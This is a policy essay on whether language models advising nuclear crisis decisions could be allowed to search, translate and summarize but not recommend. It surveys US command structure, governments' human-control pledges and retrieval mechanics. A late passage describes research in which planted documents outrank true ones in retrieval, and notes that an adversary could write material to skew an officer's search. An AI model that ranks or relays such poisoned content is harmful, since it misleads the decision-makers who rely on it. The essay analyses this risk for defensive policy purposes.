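# Language models in nuclear advice: whether search and summary can be allowed and recommendation forbidden

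## How leaders are advised in a nuclear crisis and where language models could enter

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in response to requests. Armed forces and intelligence staffs have begun to try language models for office work and analysis, which raises the question of how closely the models may be involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. One possible rule, called here the functional line, would allow a model to search, translate and summarize information for leaders and their staffs in a nuclear crisis but forbid it to recommend what to do.

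Suppose the rule is in force during a confrontation between two nuclear-armed states. A staff officer has several hundred reports (intercepts, notes on satellite images, embassy cables, foreign broadcasts in two languages) and twenty minutes before she briefs a commander, who will advise the defense secretary. The model may condense the reports to one page, but it must decline if she asks whether the bombers should disperse to other airfields. The commander will still form his view of the bombers largely from that page. How much the rule protects depends on how strongly the summary influences the decision, and judging that requires knowing who does what between the first report and the president's order.

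### From the sensor to the president

The United States is the best documented case, but other nuclear states don't all follow its model. India, for instance, has a two-tier authority with a political council under the prime minister, as Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) note in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*. NC3 refers to the people, procedures and equipment that warn, direct and control nuclear forces.

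Warning of an attack starts with satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track what follows. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes these systems as semi-automated, with software detecting and tracking and human operators interpreting the results. Three military commands share the interpretation. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* (2025), a set of written questions and answers, describes how they divide it. Space Command runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the computer system that fuses the data. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command, conducts aerospace warning for North America. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of nuclear operations, is responsible for the integrity of the whole warning system and is also assigned missile threat assessment. Together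 they judge whether the tracks are real missiles, where they are heading and how certain those conclusions are. Radar data can't show whether a launch is a test, an accident or the start of a war, so intelligence agencies supply the political and military context needed to tell.

If the warning looks serious, the president joins an emergency conference, a secure call with the defense secretary, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the commander of STRATCOM and others, or their deputies. The president hears a briefing on response options that planners drew up long before. The government keeps the details of that briefing secret, including the number and wording of the options. In a slower crisis, the same people can meet in person and consult papers from their staffs.

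The president then decides alone. Successive administrations have held that only the president can authorize or terminate the use of US nuclear weapons, and Correll endorsed that principle in his answers. It is less clear who makes the recommendation. According to Correll, the Chairman is the president's principal military advisor, although the Chairman commands no forces. At Correll's confirmation hearing, Senator Jack Reed described the commander of STRATCOM as the president's principal advisor "for all nuclear deterrent missions" (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2025). Both would presumably speak in a real conference.

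Two of Correll's answers bear on the line between informing and recommending. When asked what a recommendation on using strategic forces should include, he listed the president's objectives, the posture of the forces, the consequences of using them or not using them, and the expected effects on the vital interests of the United States and its allies. All but the first are matters of fact or forecast, and a model confined to informing could supply text on each. When asked about new warning sensors, he said that better data would help combatant commanders advise national leaders on courses of action. The command that helps to assess the threat therefore also advises on the response, so human advisers at this level do not separate the two tasks as the rule would require a model to.

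US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions, which Shanahan (2025) lists in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once led Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large AI program.

- Force management: assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces and weapons.
- Planning: developing and modifying plans for the use of nuclear weapons.
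- Situation monitoring: collecting, maintaining, assessing and disseminating information on forces, possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and world events of interest.
- Decision-making: assessment, review and consultation on the use of nuclear weapons.
- Force direction: implementing decisions to execute or terminate a strike, or to disable or destroy weapons.

Assessment is part of both the third function, situation monitoring, and the fourth, decision-making, so a rule based on function does not separate the two neatly. A drafter who allowed language models into situation monitoring but kept them out of decision-making would still be letting them assess, and would have to explain why a sentence about an adversary's intentions is harmless in one office but forbidden in another.

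### Minutes or weeks

Shanahan points out that the time leaders have to decide varies widely. In a launch-on-warning case, where a state fires back while the attacker's missiles are still in the air, they may have only a few minutes. In other cases they may have days or weeks.

A language model is probably least useful in the short crisis most people imagine, with missiles already in flight. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to cross between continents, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take much less. Detection and assessment use up part of that time. The incoming data are mostly numbers, such as speeds, headings and heat signatures, and the options are already written down, so there is little text to summarize.

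A crisis that lasts days or weeks produces a lot of text. Diplomats report conversations, foreign ministries issue statements, and analysts write up images of missile brigades leaving their garrisons. Meanwhile, leaders make many smaller decisions: whether to disperse bombers, send more submarines to sea, raise an alert level, or leave everything where it is to avoid alarming the other side. Each can raise or lower the risk of war even if no one orders a launch. A sensible scope for the rule would therefore be the nuclear advisory role, meaning any task whose output reaches the people who decide, or advise on, the use, alerting or movement of nuclear forces.

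What officials read during a long crisis also affects how they judge a sudden warning. Officials who have read for a week that an adversary is preparing to strike will interpret an ambiguous radar track differently from officials who have read that it is holding an exercise. A language model with no role in the warning system could still influence that judgment if it wrote some of what they read.

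### What the machine would be doing

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside a language model until it predicts well how a passage of text continues. Further training makes it follow requests. It writes an answer one fragment at a time, each depending on the text before it, including any documents the user has supplied. Because it works this way, the officer can use the same model for cables and broadcasts instead of separate software for each. It also means that the answer can contain a claim that is in none of her reports, and that the same request made twice can produce two different answers.

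Software in the warning system has mostly been unlike language models. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe it as narrow AI, meaning programs built for one task, such as recognizing a launch or flagging an anomaly. Many follow fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output. Planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can inspect and verify, which is difficult with a language model.

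The word "use" covers several quite different operations. They differ in what they hand to the reader, as the officer's case makes plain.

| Operation | Definition | What the officer would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Selecting documents or passages from a larger store in answer to a query | The forty reports that mention missile brigades |
| Translation | Putting a text into another language | An English version of the other side's defense minister's speech |
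| Summarization | Producing a shorter text that stands in for longer ones | One page on the past day's troop movements |
| Prioritization | Ordering items by importance or urgency, or deciding which to raise first | A list with a report of missile fuelling at the top |
| Assessment | A statement of what is probably happening or will happen, with or without a stated probability | "The movements are probably an exercise" |
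| Option list | A set of possible actions set out without endorsing one | Disperse the bombers, telephone the other capital, or wait |
| Recommendation | An output that endorses one action, or ranks actions by preference | "Disperse the bombers tonight" |

The functional line permits the first three operations and forbids the last. It does not cover prioritization, assessment or option lists, which include much of what people want from the technology. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Peters (2026) urges the Pentagon to use language models to help it understand escalation pathways, which is a form of assessment. Supporters of the functional line could disagree over whether to accept this use as information or reject it as advice.

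Permitting at least the first three has a clear appeal. Agahi expects analysts to struggle to get through the growing flow of satellite, radar and other data quickly enough in a crisis. An officer without a model who has twenty minutes and several hundred reports will read only the ones she happens to open or those whose authors she trusts, and that selection shapes the page the commander gets.

### What is known about actual use

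Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. Two months earlier, Sylvia Mishra had seemed to say the opposite in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025), where she called AI "an unavoidable reality" in many of the capabilities that feed into NC3, especially sensors and early warning.

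Much of the disagreement between Mishra and Shanahan comes from their counting different things. Mishra includes narrow AI, and her paper with Reiner gives the example of NORAD's Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. Shanahan is writing about intentions and direct integration. If NORAD's warning picture counts as part of NC3, his statement is too strong for AI in general. His statement is easier to reconcile with Mishra's account when applied only to language models, since she and Reiner also say that AI in NC3 to date has been primarily narrow. They do list "analysis and translation" among the existing support roles of narrow AI, so older software may already perform at least one operation that the functional line would permit.

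For several years, STRATCOM has said that AI will inform and speed up decisions but that people will make them. Gen. Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told a conference in 2024 that AI would enhance decision-making but must never make the decisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. In the same speech, he called for research into the risks of "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". Correll, who took over in December 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), has been at least as enthusiastic. In an interview published in June 2026, he said that AI was letting his staff "accelerate decision loops", and he promised to be deliberate about technology in the nuclear portfolio and to keep a human in the loop for decisions. At STRATCOM's annual symposium that August, he listed AI integration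 and new nuclear command systems among the modernization tasks under way, as Salem reported in *STRATCOM*.

The June interview, in DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026), also gives a public example of AI output reaching a nuclear commander. Gen. Randall Reed, who heads the command that moves US forces around the world, said AI lets his staff generate options for Correll "faster and sooner", so that Correll can develop his own options more quickly. These are options for transport and supply, and neither man said whether a language model produces them, so they may come from older planning software. Still, the officer who would advise the president on nuclear use is receiving options made with AI outside the nuclear system, and both commanders describe this as a routine gain in efficiency.

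Other evidence is weaker. Saltini and colleagues point to OpenAI's work with the three US nuclear weapons laboratories and to Anthropic's classified evaluation of its model with the Department of Energy, and conclude that advanced AI is very probably being integrated into NC3. This work is weak support for that conclusion, because the laboratories design and maintain weapons and study nuclear risks but do not brief presidents in a crisis. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues from contracts and commanders' remarks that AI is entering the systems that predict an adversary's launch before it happens. If that is right, it matters a great deal, because predicting a launch is an assessment that implies an obvious action. But the article is openly polemical, and its argument does not depend on language models in particular.

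### The way in through ordinary work

As far as the functional line is concerned, language models are more likely to enter through the less dramatic work of intelligence analysis and planning. In an interview with War on the Rocks (2026), the defense analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said the Pentagon was putting its AI effort into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions, and had already used AI for analysis and planning in the Iran campaign. This is reassuring about launch systems but less reassuring about nuclear advice, which draws on intelligence analysis and planning. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that human analysts might miss.

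Shanahan warns about this route. He considers today's language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions, and sees a real risk that models used outside the nuclear system will shape such analysis anyway. Suppose an analyst at a regional headquarters uses an approved chatbot to condense a week of reporting on one missile brigade. Her paragraph goes into a daily intelligence summary, and a planner at STRATCOM copies two sentences of it into a briefing. By the time of the emergency conference, the commander takes it as fact that the brigade has been getting ready since Tuesday. No one on the call has used a language model or knows that one was involved.

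A rule that applied only to a list of nuclear systems would miss this. According to Mishra, the US nuclear command enterprise has about 204 systems, and Saltini and colleagues write that most of them also serve conventional missions. Shanahan writes that even the fullest official descriptions leave out a "staggering number" of other networks and sensors that feed into the enterprise. At a minimum, he proposes requiring officials to disclose whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports the development of nuclear courses of action.

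The current extent of such use is not public. STRATCOM has not published a list of the AI tools its planners and watch officers use, and outsiders cannot tell whether a language model runs on any of the networks that carry warning data or nuclear orders. They also cannot tell how often text written by a model reaches a nuclear briefing through an intelligence report. If Shanahan is right that such text can be passed on without attribution, the people giving the briefing may not know either. Even less is known about Russian and Chinese practice.

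## What pledges and proposals say about informing a nuclear decision

Outsiders cannot see how much model-written text reaches nuclear briefings, so this section looks at what governments have publicly promised. Since 2022, nuclear-armed states have made several public commitments to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Most of these concern the final decision, which a model that only searches, translates and summarizes never makes. A few also mention the information used to make that decision, and these are directly relevant to drawing a line between search and summary on one side and recommendation on the other.

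None of the commitments is a treaty. Suppose a model writes the officer's one-page summary, and she skims it and passes it to the commander. Each commitment can be tested by asking whether it covers that summary and, if so, what it would require. A government that "affirms" a need has also promised less than one that says it "will" do something.

### "Informing and executing"

The broadest wording comes from France, the United Kingdom and the United States. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the three governments said they "will maintain" human control of, and involvement in, every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, and called this long-standing policy. The paper does not mention AI, so the promise applies to any machine or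 procedure that might displace people.

"Informing" seems to cover the officer's page. If a commander forms his view of a crisis largely from one summary, writing that summary is plausibly an action critical to informing the decision. But the three governments did not define "critical", and an official could argue that one page among dozens is dispensable and that only the warning data and the emergency briefing count as critical. The analyst's paragraph about a missile brigade, which a planner later copies into a briefing, is even harder to classify, because when she writes it, nobody knows that it will matter.

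If the pledge does cover the page, it requires human control and involvement, but a person need not write the page. An officer who requests the summary, reads it and chooses to send it on is certainly involved, though it is less clear that she controls it. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), an analysis by Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, quotes an account of what a human "in the loop" has meant in practice: people who "verify and analyze the information" from the command systems, handle technical problems and make the launch decisions. Operators can verify a radar track by comparing it with other sensors. To verify a summary of several hundred reports, the officer would have to read many of them, and she has twenty minutes. A strict reading of the pledge would therefore remove much of the time saving that makes the summary attractive, while a loose reading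 would allow almost any summary.

The same wording does not distinguish information from advice. A recommendation also informs a decision, so a model that urged the officer to disperse the bombers would meet the pledge on the same terms as one that summarized her reports. The pledge covers more than the functional line does but requires less. It also applies only to decisions about employment. Dispersing bombers or raising an alert is not employment, so, read literally, the pledge does not cover a page that shapes only those choices, even though such a page is well within the nuclear advisory role.

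Defenders of model-written summaries could cite another promise in the paper. The three governments say they will keep procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". Software that quickly condenses reports leaves more time for deliberation. That argument works only if the officer can trust the summary without using the saved time to check it.

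The United States has made a similar commitment on its own. According to the Arms Control Association, the Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a person in the loop for "actions critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end nuclear use. The administration repeated the promise in an October 2024 framework on AI in national security.

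The Trump administration has kept the idea. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the US report to this year's treaty review conference, in which the government undertakes to "retain" a human in the loop in every case, both for "informing" the president's decisions on nuclear employment and for "executing" them. This wording drops the qualifier "actions critical to". Read literally, it is broader than the earlier version, because it would apply to any informing, including the officer's page, but it may equally be an abbreviation. Either way, "a human in the loop" is a lower standard than "human control and involvement", since one person somewhere in the process would satisfy it.

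In 2023 the State Department took the phrase to a larger group of states when it launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI, a set of voluntary guidelines. Shanahan reports that the draft asked governments, as a best practice, to maintain human control and involvement, in almost the words of the 2022 paper, but that the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association described the declaration in 2024 as if the nuclear recommendation were still there, but Shanahan's account is more specific, and Kimball, who directs the association, now agrees with it. The declaration therefore covers neither the officer's page nor a launch order. Neither Shanahan nor Kimball gives a reason for the deletion. It doesn't show that governments objected to "informing" in particular, because the drafters also deleted "executing".

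### Promises about the decision alone

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the read-outs Kimball quotes. This pledge doesn't cover the officer's page. It doesn't cover a model's recommendation either, since a president who follows a machine's advice exactly still makes the decision in the ordinary sense. They also stressed the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", which could apply to a summary but sets no standard that a government could clearly fail to meet.

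If control in the 2024 statement required sound information, every misleading briefing by a human aide would breach the statement. That reading is too broad, though the argument that a president misled by a faulty summary is not really in control of the decision has some philosophical merit.

Congress passed a still narrower law the same year. The 2024 law, which Kimball cites, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out the president's orders takes "positive human actions". Because execution starts only after the president has decided, the words Kimball quotes would be relevant to a machine that sent a launch order by itself, but not to anything the president read beforehand.

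In its May 2026 report to the treaty conference, also in Kimball's notes, Russia says it "ensures" that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". That field is wide enough to include intelligence summaries, but a decisive role for people leaves machines free to play any lesser one, so a Russian staff officer who used a model to condense reports would hardly contradict that statement. India limited its position on human control to the decision itself. Its delegate told a UN disarmament debate in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). He also acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control raises real questions, but he proposed no limit on its use there.

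The newest understanding, reached by Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, is also the loosest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI is short for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A nuclear launch is a major military action, but he did not mention nuclear weapons.

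Involvement is a weaker condition than the human control of 2024. Bessent's sentence also implies that the machine makes decisions and people take part in them, whereas Biden and Xi kept the decision itself in human hands. However, Bessent was speaking in a television interview, so his exact wording may not be significant. The Chinese account is different. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That is a broad proposal by one side. Neither account clearly covers a summary, because a summary is not a military decision and a person reads it before anyone acts.

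Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The joint declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen on the day of the meeting does not clarify this. It repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). AI was not among its other subjects, which Croucher (2026) lists in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* as UN reform, fuel supplies and international courts.

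### The General Assembly's resolution

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly took a different approach and applied its rule to equipment. Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. It also "urges" the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Despite the word "demands", the Assembly's resolutions do not bind its members.

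Under this wording, whether the demand covers the officer's page depends on where the model runs. If it runs on a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network, the demand applies, and a summarizing program under a competent supervisor would meet it. If the page comes from an approved chatbot at a regional headquarters, the demand does not apply, even though the same sentences may end up in the same briefing. NC3 shares most of its systems with conventional missions, so governments would have some freedom to decide which networks count.

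The preamble comes closer to addressing the content of what leaders read. In it, the Assembly expresses concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and about AI producing "hallucinations and flawed, inaccurate or misleading outputs and understandings". A summary that invented a troop movement would fit that description. But a preamble gives reasons and imposes no duty. This one is also mostly about error, and a summary can give a commander a one-sided picture even if every sentence in it is true.

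The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents, including the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea. The committee vote a month earlier was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-weapon state either voted against the resolution or abstained. China was not among the nine, so it must have abstained.

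France and Britain voted against the resolution, although its preamble takes note of their own pledge on "informing and executing". On the same day the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with five abstentions, and neither country opposed it or abstained. They therefore seem to object to the Assembly setting terms for nuclear command, so their opposition is poor evidence of how they would receive a rule about summaries. The Assembly also placed the subject on its agenda for the session that began in September 2026.

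| Commitment | Operative verb | What it covers | The officer's model-written page |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, British and US working paper, 2022 | "will maintain" | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use | Covered if "critical"; human control and involvement required |
| Political Declaration, final text | None on nuclear weapons | Military AI in general | Not covered as nuclear advice |
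| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | "affirmed the need" | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not covered |
| US law, 2024 | AI should not "compromise" | Execution of the president's decisions | Not covered |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | "demands", "urges" | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Covered only if the model runs inside such a system |
| US treaty report, 2026 | "retain" | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Covered; a human in the loop is enough |
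| Russian treaty report, 2026 | "ensures" | The field of nuclear weapons | Perhaps covered; lesser machine roles allowed |
| Indian statement, 2026 | "should be taken by humans" | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not covered |
| Trump-Xi understanding, 2026, as Bessent described it | "agreed" | Military decisions and major military actions | Not covered |

None of these commitments treats a recommendation differently from a summary. Those that mention "informing" a decision cover both, while those that mention only the decision cover neither. A state that pledged to allow search and summary but forbid recommendation would be making a new kind of promise, and could not present it as clarifying an old one. The two US-Chinese understandings suggest that it might be hard to get rivals to join, since both concern decisions or actions, and the "informing" language has so far appeared only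 in national policy and in a paper among allies.

### Three positions on machine advice

Some public proposals would prohibit particular functions. In the clearest recent example, Kimball told a meeting of Nobel laureates in July 2026 that the human-in-the-loop principle, "while necessary, is clearly insufficient". He proposed that, whoever is in the loop, algorithms that assist early warning should have no physical connection to launch authority, and AI-assisted software should not select targets for nuclear war plans or choose new ones after nuclear use has begun.

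Kimball fears that leaders with little time would receive a menu of countermoves that an algorithm had devised. He would therefore forbid a model from listing targeting options, even if it endorsed none of them. Outside targeting, his ban is narrower than the functional line. It would not cover a model that recommended dispersing the bombers, because that model would not be selecting a target.

The Arms Control Association had earlier proposed a "firebreak" between the systems that warn of an attack and those that authorize a nuclear response. A person would have to translate the output of the first into input for the second. This works as a safeguard for alarms, since someone must look at the track, judge it and act before anything further happens. It is much weaker for prose, because the officer could meet the requirement by reading the model's text aloud without judging it.

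Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this functional line. Kimball and the Arms Control Association come closest to its ban on recommendations, but both are also wary of the search and summary it would allow, so its supporters could not count on either for backing. Kimball cites with approval Shanahan's judgment that language models are too brittle for intelligence analysis in support of nuclear decisions. The association considers it premature to rely on algorithms even for finding patterns in early-warning data. Its analysts argue that because real data on nuclear operations are scarce, developers would have to use simulations, and a program trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might learn warning signs that mean little in practice. That objection concerns specialized warning software and applies less directly to a model that summarizes embassy cables.

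Shanahan is among those who think informing itself needs restriction, or at least disclosure. He welcomes the consensus on human launch decisions but thinks it overshadows a harder problem, AI's influence on what leaders believe. Everyone understands the danger of automated launch, and governments can prohibit it fairly easily, but this influence is more diffuse. Errors from one model can pass into the next system and grow, and he doubts that anyone in a real crisis would have time to ask how AI had shaped the intelligence.

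Shanahan therefore wants three things done beforehand: studies of AI in the intelligence and conventional systems around nuclear command, deliberate attempts to make those systems fail, and reports to senior leaders on the most likely and most dangerous influences. At a minimum, he wants any use of generative AI in assessments disclosed. He would accept outright prohibitions if the studies show that the combined effects are bad enough. He still expects AI to be valuable at little risk in warhead design and weapon safety.

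From Shanahan's position, allowing search and summary but forbidding recommendation seems misguided, because it permits the activity that worries him most. The best reply is that human staffs also select, omit and misjudge, so a model's use should be judged by how much it adds to the errors leaders already face. Shanahan partly concedes this, writing that some incremental effects might not differ much from those of the period before AI. He argues from experience and from reasoning about how failures combine, and does not estimate how often a model-written summary would change a leader's mind.

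Others accept machine advice as long as a person has the authority to decide. Peters argues most plainly for the advice itself, urging the Pentagon in a Heritage Foundation article to use language models to understand escalation pathways. The safeguard is clearest in statements by two commanders of STRATCOM. Gen. Cotton told senators in March 2025 that AI would remain "subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans" (quoted by Shanahan). A year later Correll told a House panel, in a statement Kimball cites, that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and enabled the "analysis and interpretation" of large data streams. Interpreting data is a form of assessment, and neither commander ruled out recommendations in these passages.

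This position fits what Washington and Beijing have both affirmed, and nobody has to judge whether each sentence informs or advises. It also allows a leader to hear a useful warning, for instance that the other side may take the dispersal of bombers as preparation to attack. Its weakness is that the authority to reject advice does little good if the leader never uses it. Kimball raises the problem of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the usual checking, which he expects to be worse in people under stress.

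The proposals would treat a model's assessment differently. Suppose the model writes, at the bottom of the officer's page, "If the bombers disperse, the other side will probably raise its own alert." Peters would presumably welcome this sentence. Shanahan would want the commander to know that a model wrote it, and might not want it there at all. Kimball's ban on AI targeting would not cover it. The functional line neither permits nor forbids assessments, so it doesn't settle whether this one is allowed. Whether the sentence belongs on the page depends largely on how much it would influence the commander, and neither Shanahan nor Kimball quantifies that.

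## How search and translation select what a reader sees

A search tool influences a commander even though, as supporters of the functional line can point out, it adds no opinion and only returns what people wrote. An officer with twenty minutes will read what the search returns and little else, so the way the search works determines much of what she knows. Part of this influence can be measured, because anyone with the full set of documents can count what the search left out.

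### From request to answer

Many systems that answer questions from a store of documents use retrieval-augmented generation. Software first finds passages that match the request, and a language model then writes an answer from them. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (Caballero and Jenkins, 2024) describes a prototype at the Air Force Test Center that used this method to draft flight-test plans and reports. Flight testing differs greatly from nuclear advice, but a tool for the officer's cables would go through much the same steps, and material can be lost at nearly every one.

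Search software first cuts each document into passages, often of a few hundred words. Suppose one passage of an embassy cable about a missile brigade ends "The brigade left its garrison on Tuesday" and the next begins "It does so every October." A search can return the first passage without the second, and the reader would not see that the brigade does this every year. The split depends on the passage length, which an engineer probably chose months before the crisis without considering cases like this.

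Next, a neural network called an embedding model converts every passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. The network is trained to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings. Each passage gets only one list, however many subjects it mentions, so one clause about an exercise in a long passage about fuel convoys may hardly change the numbers.

The officer's query also becomes a vector. The software compares it with each passage, commonly by cosine similarity:

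cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the query's vector and d is the passage's. The dot product, q · d, multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, while |q| and |d| are the lengths of the vectors. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With lists of two numbers, a query at (4, 3) and a passage at (3, 4) have a dot product of 24 and lengths of 5 each, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. A passage at (0, 5) would score 15/25, or 0.6. The score measures how closely a passage resembles the query, not whether the passage is true, its source is reliable, or it would change anyone's mind.

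The software then keeps the k passages with the highest scores, where k is a number chosen by a developer or the user. It drops the passage ranked k + 1, even if that passage scored only slightly lower.

In many systems, a second model then reranks the remaining passages, and often only the top few go forward. Reranking can correct a poor ordering, but it can't bring back a passage that the first search missed. The language model then writes its answer and may leave out still more. The officer sees the answer and perhaps a list of sources. She probably chose only the wording of her query, and nothing on her screen shows what was left out.

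### Four hundred reports

Recall, the standard measure of what a search misses, is the share of all relevant documents that the search returns. In a hypothetical case, an officer has 400 reports, 40 of them relevant to what the adversary's missile brigades are doing. Thirty of those suggest preparation for an attack and ten suggest an exercise. She searches for "attack preparations" and gets the top 20 results, of which 18 suggest an attack and 2 suggest an exercise.

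She therefore sees 18 of the 30 relevant attack reports, a recall of 0.6, and 2 of the 10 relevant exercise reports, a recall of 0.2. Exercise reports make up 25% of the relevant record but only 10% of what she sees. All twenty reports she sees are genuine and relevant, so if she opens every one to check the machine's work, she will find nothing wrong.

She got a one-sided answer without asking for one. Her query named the danger that worried her, as most people's would, and reports that used the same words scored higher. Other choices would have given her a different impression. The results below are also invented, but they are plausible for a reasonably good search.

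| Search | Attack reports returned | Exercise reports returned | Recall, attack | Recall, exercise | Exercise share of relevant reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 relevant reports | 30 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 25% |
| "Attack preparations", k = 20 | 18 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 10% |
| "Missile brigade activity", k = 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| "Attack preparations", k = 40 | 27 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 18% |
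| Ten places for "attack preparations", ten for "signs of an exercise" | 12 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 40% |

The neutral query restores the proportions but still misses half of the relevant reports, and it depends on someone under pressure thinking to phrase it that way. Raising k to 40 finds more of both kinds but doubles the reading and, in this case, brings in seven irrelevant reports. A forced search for contrary evidence finds most of the exercise reports but makes them look more common than they are. A commander who saw twelve reports against eight might think the evidence nearly balanced, when the full record is three to one. To prevent this, the software would have to show the totals alongside the results, and to count them it would first have to judge which of the two explanations each report supports.

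The exercise explanation doesn't necessarily deserve a weight of 25% either. The thirty attack reports might all come from one satellite pass, and a single intercepted exercise order could be stronger evidence than all of them. An analyst can adjust the weights to account for this, but only for reports she has seen.

If the officer had no tool and opened 20 of the 400 reports at random, she could expect to find one or two about attack preparation, and she would have about a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten exercise reports. The skewed search shows her two of those ten. Even a skewed search can therefore help someone short of time a great deal. But it can also mislead her, because twenty relevant reports that nearly all agree look like a finding, whereas after twenty random ones she would know that she had learned little.

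### Biases that researchers have measured

Real retrieval tools also miss many relevant passages. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested six retrievers that search by comparing vectors, using a standard set of questions and about 2.7 million passages. When each retriever returned ten passages, recall ranged from 0.41 to 0.75, so even the best missed about a quarter of the relevant passages.

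To find the causes, they then built 250 pairs of documents for each test from Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked individual facts, changing one feature at a time. The retrievers scored a document higher if it was short, stated the fact near the beginning, repeated the name from the question, or spelled the name exactly as the question did. They attribute the effect of length to the retriever compressing the whole document into one vector, so that unrelated text dilutes the useful sentence. In one failed search, "esteban gomez" did not match "estevao gomes". An officer looking for a general whose name three embassies spell differently could miss reports in the same way.

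The effects were much larger in combination. Another test paired a document that repeated the name at the top but lacked the answer with one that contained the answer in the middle of unrelated sentences. Eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in between 0.4% and 8% of pairs. Fayyaz and colleagues designed these pairs to provoke failure, so the figures don't measure how often an ordinary search goes wrong, but they do indicate what someone could achieve on purpose. When the team added a false answer to the misleading document, the retrievers scored it above the true one every time, and GPT-4o models that answered from it did worse than with no document. In a crisis, the adversary writes some of the material in the officer's store, including broadcasts and official statements, and could word it to rank highly in her search tool.

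Some systems have a language model rewrite the user's request before the search runs. *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) examines how this rewriting affects the same four biases: length, position, repetition and exact wording. The rewriting could replace the officer's "attack preparations" with something more neutral, or replace a neutral phrase with a less neutral one, and she wouldn't know unless the tool displayed the new query.

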